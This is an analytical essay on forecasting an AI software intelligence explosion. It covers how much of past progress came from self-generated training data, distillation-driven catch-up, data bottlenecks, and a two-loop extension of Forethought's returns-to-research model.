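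*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year. That is still far below the tens of billions they spend on compute, but the gap narrows if one counts their own employees' time and the compute they use to produce data.

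Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading developers. He told the publication that a shortage of human expertise limits the whole business. His company trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, and only so many people are good enough at attacking models to design the tasks. He warned that anyone who scales up too fast will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells this expertise, so he has a reason to stress its scarcity, but the sums that developers pay suggest they agree with him.

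An outsider who sees reinforcement learning but not these purchases will overestimate the loop share. The size of the error is unclear, because the price of a purchase doesn't measure its effect. Some of the purchased data may also be partly model-written. If a vendor's staff use a language model to draft tasks, a developer that buys those tasks is partly buying teacher data, or even text from its own model.

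People disagree about whether this human contribution will stay necessary. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that much of what an AI researcher knows is unwritten, so a model could not learn it without months or years of new data collection. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects better learning methods to reduce the need for data, because people learn from far less. For example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The published training recipes of past models can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much a future learning method could do with little data.

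Public estimates also leave out the compute that developers use to generate data. A Transformer article mentions guesses of around 20% of all compute, which would mean billions of dollars a year at each large company. The article gives no source for these guesses, so the figure is only a rough indication. It also cites research that found that most research and development compute goes to producing data and running internal experiments rather than to final training runs.

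An estimate that counts only the final training run will mistake the compute used to generate data for software progress. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 20 to generate data and 20 for the final run. Leaving aside experiments, the model took 40 units to produce, so an analyst who sees only the final run overstates its efficiency by a factor of two. If earlier models in the same line generated the data, that factor is probably counted in the loop share, the part of progress credited to self-generated data.

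This error is limited. If the developer had generated no data the year before, the change would account for about 30% of a tenfold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. It would add nothing in later years unless data generation took a growing share of the budget. But the error can be far larger when the data came from a much bigger model whose own training the analyst also leaves out, as with DistilBERT.

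### Why fast catch-up says little about the leader

Follower labs have been matching older models with far less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose estimate of 20-fold progress a year is among those Anson Ho collected, measured this for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he tracked the smallest training run that had reached it so far and calculated how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was about 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-measured scores was close to 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

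New methods alone are unlikely to explain a 16-fold gain in a year, but the gain could come from followers learning from the leader's outputs rather than from models training on their own data. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it must improve in some other way. Suppose one leader improves only through its researchers' ideas, and another only through traces its own models wrote. Once either sells access to its model, followers can collect its answers and train a cheaper copy. They would catch up at the same speed in both cases, so the speed doesn't show which kind of leader they are following.

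Developers who come second also have advantages unrelated to data. They know the result is possible, and they can often read how someone achieved it. Later models have also had more opportunities to train on the benchmarks in the index or on problems like them.

Some of the compute saved in training a model is used later, when people run it. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. But it did so with reasoning turned on, and it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens. His figures also mostly leave out the compute for reasoning training and for any teacher model.

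Scher says his result measures catch-up, and that progress at the frontier is a separate quantity that is much harder to measure. If the distillation allegations are even partly true, catch-up rates partly measure how easily followers can copy a leader. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Using catch-up rates to estimate the feedback loop in a takeoff model would therefore mean assuming that the leader can do alone what followers do with the leader's help.

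### What developers would have to report

Li and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should publish with every dataset and training recipe. For reinforcement learning, they ask who wrote the problems, who wrote the traces, where the model practised, what supplied the reward, and how large the budget was. For datasets, they want the mix of sources, the generator, the teacher, the filter, and whether the developer removed test questions. A claim that a problem is hard should come with the base model, the number of attempts, the pass rate and the date, because a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for a later one.

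For agents, they want complete recordings that others can replay, including failed attempts. Developers often keep only the clean successes, which removes the mistakes and recoveries that the model learned from. A developer that reports a higher score should also say how many different examples it used, how often it reused each one, how much compute went into training and testing, and whether it changed the verifier.

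These facts would let an outsider see what changed between two models, but not how much each change contributed. Measuring that would take further controlled runs, even for R1, whose account is unusually detailed. A company has an obvious incentive not to name a rival as the source of traces it took in breach of the rival's terms. Li and colleagues' lists also have no separate entries for experts' hours or the compute used to generate data.

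The table matches each hidden fact with its likely effect on an outsider's estimate and with the disclosure that would help most.

| Hidden fact | Effect on the estimated loop share | Disclosure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning model started from a newer base model | Too large | The exact base model |
| The predecessor had already learned from the developer's own reasoning model | Too small | The author of each sample in both models |
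| A rival's model wrote traces, tasks or grades | Too large | The authors of the traces and problems, and the source of the reward |
| Web text came from the developer's own models | Too small | The origin of the pretraining text |
| Web text came from other developers' models | Too large | The origin of the pretraining text |
| Experts built the tasks and environments | Too large | The source of the problems, plus the hours or money spent |
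| Compute went into generating data | Too large | Total compute, with data generation listed separately |
| Test questions were in the training data | Usually too large | Checks for test questions, and scores on new tests |

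## Why would a takeoff model need a separate loop parameter, and how does the split set its value?

Published takeoff models have a term for the research loop but none for the data loop. Adding the data loop requires a loop parameter, d, which measures how strongly a model's capability improves later models through the data it generates. The loop share s sets the value of d. It also determines how far to lower r, the returns to research, because the usual estimates of r already include whatever self-generated data contributed.

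### The standard model and its threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the standard model with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two researchers three months, the third takes four researchers four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes a little over one, and progress accelerates.

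At the threshold, each doubling of software takes twice as many papers as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the fizzling case, r is about 0.63, because the papers triple while software doubles. In the accelerating case, r is about 1.7.

The general version has the form

growth rate of S = a × R^λ / S^β

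S is the level of software, R is research input and a is a constant. Software counts as having doubled when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system's ability improves enough to help research as much as doubling the copies would. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast improvements get harder to find.

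If software grows at a steady rate, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as S^β. Writing g for the number of doublings a year, this gives

λ g_R = β g_S, so r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

An analyst can therefore estimate r from the growth rates of software and research input, without knowing λ or β. If software doubles three times a year while research input doubles 2.5 times a year, r is 1.2.

If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, research input grows in step with software, so S can replace R in the equation. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before.

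### Estimating r

The best data on r comes from image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency in that field doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the image recognition figure and adjusts it for conditions after automation.

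| Step | Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods such as those behind o1 add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgment | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

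The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of how long efficiency took to double in image recognition. Epoch AI's estimate was nine months. OpenAI's was 16 months, measured at a fixed level of performance, which leaves out gains that appear only at larger scale. The last row assumes that r shrinks steadily to zero as software approaches the best that any algorithm could achieve.

Forethought gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. Most of the adjustments are rough guesses, and any one of them could move r across the threshold. The starting figure is also for a different kind of AI than the language models that would do the research.

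For language models, the estimate of r depends heavily on the rate of software progress. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that earlier work assumed a threefold gain a year, but he now guesses tenfold. That raises the rate from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year, which would roughly double r if the estimate of research input stayed the same.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures research input through spending. It weights the growth rates of researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants by their shares of the research budget. Outsiders have almost no data on the compute that runs AI assistants, but the paper collects estimates that staff numbers at leading developers grow two- to threefold a year, that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that researchers account for around a third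 of the cost of a model. Together, these figures suggest research input doubles about 1.6 times a year. The returns to research are then about 1.0 if software improves threefold a year and 2.1 if it improves tenfold. Both figures include the benefit of growing compute, so they would be lower if compute stopped growing.

### Where data sits in the published models

Forethought's 2025 model explicitly counts data as part of software, so self-generated data is included in g_S, the numerator of r. Eth and Davidson list language models writing their own training data among the ways AI already helps researchers. In their model, this is part of the research loop.

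Forethought acknowledges that its model doesn't distinguish progress through synthetic data from progress through new algorithms, but says that, as far as it can tell, this doesn't bias the results in any direction. That would be true if both kinds of progress responded to automation in the same way. But research input grows with the number and ability of AI researchers, while the supply of synthetic data grows with the compute spent generating it and the quality of the model that generates it. If compute stops growing, the two kinds of progress will slow down by different amounts.

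Cunningham and colleagues come closest to modeling a separate data loop. In their fullest model, data is an input to AI capabilities, better AI raises economic output, and higher output brings in more data. This loop runs through customers and money, but a model that learns from its own traces needs neither. A loop for that kind of learning can still be added using their mathematics, in which a loop's strength is the product of the effects along its path and the strengths of separate loops add up. Software accelerates by itself when the total exceeds 1.

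The minimal model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a single gain, for the effect of better AI on research productivity. It also includes a delay before that effect occurs and a measure of how much harder further progress becomes, but no loop for self-generated data.

### A model with two loops

The following extension is an original illustration and does not come from any published model. Its purpose is to show how the loop share would enter the calculation. It splits software into two factors:

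S = A × D

A is the part of S that comes from research, including research into collecting and filtering data, and D is the part that comes from self-generated data. If the loop share is s, then a fraction s of the yearly doublings in S came from D and the remaining 1 − s came from A.

For A, the standard model still applies with a smaller numerator. Research produced only (1 − s) g_S doublings a year, so the returns to research proper are

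r_A = (1 − s) r

For D, let Q be the compute that writes the traces. A doubling of software lets the same compute write twice as many traces, or better ones worth the same, so the supply of traces grows by g_Q + g_S doublings a year. The loop parameter d is the number of times D doubles for each doubling of this supply:

d = s g_S / (g_Q + g_S)

Now suppose AI automates all research, while Q and experiment compute stay fixed. Each time research doubles A, software more than doubles, because the better model also writes better traces, which improve software again. Each doubling of A leads to 1/(1 − d) doublings of S, and therefore of research input. A needs 1/r_A doublings of research input to double again. Progress accelerates if the research input gained is more than A needs, which gives the condition

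r_A + d > 1

Suppose software doubles three times a year, trace-writing compute doubles twice a year, and r is 1.2, Forethought's median. If self-generated data accounts for 30% of past progress, r_A is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 and d is 0.9/5 = 0.18. Their sum is 1.02, just enough for progress to accelerate. If the share is 60%, r_A is 0.48, d is 0.36, and their sum is 0.84, so progress slows down.

The table adds two more of Forethought's median assumptions, that automation initially speeds up research eightfold and that doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel multiplies the pace by 2^0.3. The table leaves out the limits on software, which would slow progress in every row.

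| Loop share | r_A | d | Sum | Initial speed-up of software progress | Doubling time after ten doublings, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 8.0× | 0.71× |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 6.8× | 0.95× |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 5.0× | 2.0× |

A larger data loop makes takeoff slower in this example. In the past, the supply of traces grew both because models improved and because developers spent more compute on writing traces. With compute fixed, only model improvement still drives that growth. Fixing compute slows research less here, because an r of 1.2 already allows for it.

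The sum of the two loops is an average of r and another number, weighted by the loop share:

r_A + d = (1 − s) r + s × g_S / (g_Q + g_S)

The fraction at the end is 0.6 in the example, and it can't exceed 1 unless developers had been cutting the compute they spend on traces. So if r is 1 or less, no loop share can push the sum above 1. If r is 1.2 and the fraction is 0.6, any share above a third brings the sum below 1. Under these assumptions, separating out the data loop can turn a forecast of acceleration into one of a fizzle, but not the reverse. Forethought's single r therefore biases the result toward acceleration whenever r is above 1 and self-generated data has contributed anything.

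The loop affects progress even before automation. With d at 0.18, any improvement that researchers make leads to 1/(1 − 0.18), or about 1.22, times as many software doublings as it would without the loop. This effect could explain part of today's rapid progress without implying that progress would speed up by itself.

### Counting the same progress twice

A forecaster who takes r from the literature and adds d without first reducing r counts the progress from self-generated data twice. Suppose r is 0.8 and half of past progress came from self-generated data, with the same growth rates as before. The correct values are r_A = 0.4 and d = 0.3, which add up to 0.7, so the model forecasts a fizzle. Adding d to the full r gives 1.1, and the model forecasts an intelligence explosion from the same evidence.

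The error is always s times r, here 0.4, because progress from self-generated data is counted once in d and again in r as if researchers had produced it.

A forecaster can also cut r too far, because the loop share and r must describe the same progress. Forethought's estimate starts from image classifiers, which owed little or nothing to models writing their own reasoning. Reasoning training enters that estimate only through the post-training factor of 1.45. Even if self-generated data supplied all of that factor, it would account for at most 31% of the result. A forecaster who estimated a loop share of 60% from recent reasoning models and used it to cut Forethought's 1.2 would remove progress that the estimate never included. With a share of 31%, the sum is 1.01.

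Overlooking the compute that wrote the traces also distorts the result, because it inflates g_S and with it both r and d.

### Steady growth and separate causes

The formulas assume that software, research input and trace-writing compute all grew at constant rates, but the arrival of reasoning models may have been a one-off jump. Suppose software doubled six times in two years and self-generated data supplied 1.8 of those doublings, a share of 30%. If all 1.8 came in the first few months, when developers adopted RLVR, and later traces added nothing, the loop's strength is now zero. The formula would still give d = 0.18 and a sum of 1.02, although the correct sum would be 0.84, from research alone.

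A long average can also hide a new loop. If developers used self-generated data only in the last two of six years, a 10% share over the whole period means a 30% share in those two years. In the small experiments with repeated rounds of training, most of the gain came early, which fits a one-off jump better than a steady loop, but these experiments don't cover what the largest developers do.

The formulas also assume that the contributions of research and data can be separated, which is often not possible in RLVR. In the four invented training runs used earlier to divide credit, self-generated data gets 16% of the gain, measured in compute multiples, if it is added first and 70% if it is added last. With r at 1.2, those shares give sums of 1.10 and 0.78. Averaging over both orders gives a share of 43% and a sum of 0.94. The forecast therefore depends on the rule used to divide credit, and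 no experiment can determine which rule is right.

If research makes traces more useful, d should rise as research advances, and a constant d would understate the loop. But the two factors could also limit each other. Cunningham and colleagues work through a case where AI improves only one of the two processes a system needs, and total compute is the sum of what each process uses. Suppose each process uses half the compute. Cutting one process's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total by just under half, and further progress on that process can save little more. If self-generated data improves only some of what a model needs, software progress could speed up and then stall, which the product A × D would not capture.

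Calculating D also requires assuming that the gain credited to self-generated data came from the traces alone, although problems and verifiers became more plentiful as traces did. If half of that gain came from more and better problems, d in the first example falls from 0.18 to 0.09 and the sum falls from 1.02 to 0.93. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI could replace humans in supplying problems and verifiers.

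### The human-quality ceiling

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson defines a rough "human-quality ceiling" as the best data developers could easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Examples are an expert's step-by-step record of how to design an experiment and an environment in which a model has to rebuild a complex piece of real software.

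Davidson thinks that past improvements in data only raised its quality toward this ceiling. Filters removed text far below it, and synthetic data added more text close to it. Developers now pay for data very near the ceiling. OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. To go above the ceiling, AI would have to think for a long time about each demonstration to write better ones than any it had seen, or build environments that teach it to make better software than any that exists. Davidson therefore concedes that forecasts based on past software progress, including his own, have been too aggressive if data quality drove much of that progress and becomes harder to improve.

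He still expects progress to accelerate. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so AI should be able to produce data above the human level, and reinforcement learning already does. More importantly, he argues that losing the supply of human data makes every later step harder by about the same amount. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months. The whole sequence then lasts 12 months instead of 8, but each doubling is still faster than the one before.

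In the equation for software growth, a constant handicap lowers a and leaves r unchanged. If the handicap instead grew by 40% with every doubling, each doubling would take 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 times as long as the last, and progress would slow down. Davidson gives a reason to expect a constant handicap, but no measurement. He also notes that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

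Davidson also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that AI invents would have none. AI could write similar examples itself, but he says synthetic data often teaches models less well than human data, and purely synthetic training sets often do worse than mixtures. Part of the data loop's output would then go into keeping models competent at their own new methods instead of making the models better. He expects developers to overcome this with learning methods that need fewer examples. He would be surprised if the data bottlenecks together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

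He worries less about running out of data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

### Reed, Patel and Lambert against

Tom Reed thinks too much of an AI researcher's knowledge is unwritten. He gave Transformer an extreme example of how to collect such knowledge, with every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects developers would need months of such recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. Together, these delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. He also thinks an automated researcher would be worst at inventing new paradigms, the skill Davidson relies on for methods that learn from less data.

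Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the experiment that crossed recipes with text, expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field where people want them to be competent. Skeptics add that models can't write realistic data about messy situations until they understand those situations, and that they would need the same data to gain that understanding.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI can do all AI research, since developers may have to build training data for most parts of the job. Reed's objection applies largely to the period before that point, when r does not yet matter. Patel's applies mainly to work outside AI development, which Davidson expects AI to learn quickly afterward. They disagree most directly on whether AI could find a learning method that needs far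 less data. Past loop shares are weak evidence on this question because they describe methods that needed a lot of data.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, doubts the strength of the research loop itself. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that progress will look "more linear than exponential". AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1–3% of performance. He also expects rapidly diminishing returns from running more agents, because similar models propose similar ideas and a few people still have to direct the agents.

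Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 30 parallel workers speed up the whole by a factor of 7.7, 300 workers by 9.7, and no number of workers by more than 10. Forethought's model also has a penalty for working in parallel, but it stays constant. At the model's median setting, each tenfold increase in AI researchers doubles the pace of progress, however many there already are. If Lambert is right, r would look high in past data, when there were few researchers, and then fall as AI multiplied them.

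Lambert's evidence is mostly his own experience. He recalls that enthusiasm for automated machine learning during his PhD, between 2017 and 2022, never changed his job. One reader replied that better models will write more useful synthetic data, especially in mathematics, where the supply is almost unlimited, and that this will outweigh the growing complexity. The reader gives no figures for the strength of this data loop. Lambert's point about similar copies also applies to it, because traces from copies of one model may add little variety.

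### How scale dependence changes r

Some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs, so part of the progress credited to research may really come from growing compute. Davidson suggests that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, and he thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. He counts this slowdown as a shortage of compute, since it would happen however much data was available.

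Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes the 9/16 cut for fixed hardware, so halving it would count that cut twice. If the cut were one half instead of 9/16, that step would lower r from 3 to 1.5, and the final estimate would be about 1.05. With a loop share of 30%, the sum of the two loops would then be about 0.91.

Ho wrote for Epoch AI that, to his knowledge, no existing analysis treats the scaling of training compute as a source of software progress, so existing analyses all overstate the returns to research. Forethought's cut is at least a rough attempt to correct for this, but it comes from image recognition, and the right figure for language models could be quite different. If most of the efficiency gains in language models came from a few scale-dependent changes, the cut should be larger than half.

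Ho thinks scale may matter less for progress driven by data. He raises the possibility that AI could cause an intelligence explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. The two-loop model counts designing environments as research, so this would mean that r_A stays high when compute stops growing, and it would not require a large d. An analyst who applies a scale cut to the data loop should avoid cutting it twice, because holding Q fixed already removes the gains from spending more compute on traces.

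Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but he still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

### How strong the research loop is now

Both r and the two-loop condition assume that AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how close the current, partly automated loop is to sustaining itself. They multiply how much software improves with more research by how much research effort rises with more capable AI and by how much capability rises with better software. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

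They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that engineers report. The loop would then have about 60% of the strength required for self-sustaining acceleration.

A separate data loop would not fill the gap of 0.4. Supplying that 0.4 would require a loop share of two thirds at the growth rates used above. But crediting two thirds of past progress to data would also cut the research loop from 0.6 to 0.2, so the two loops would still sum to 0.6.

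The 9% figure is weak because it depends on how much faster engineers say they work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which gave a gain of roughly fourfold. Anthropic also reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, but all these measures are rising, and the paper doesn't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

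Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at mathematics, coding and algorithm optimization, where answers are easy to check, but more slowly at work that affects the wider economy. Self-generated data favors the same easily checked tasks because it depends on a verifier. A loop share measured on mathematics and coding benchmarks might therefore be fairly accurate for the skills that AI research needs but too high for most other work.

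In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
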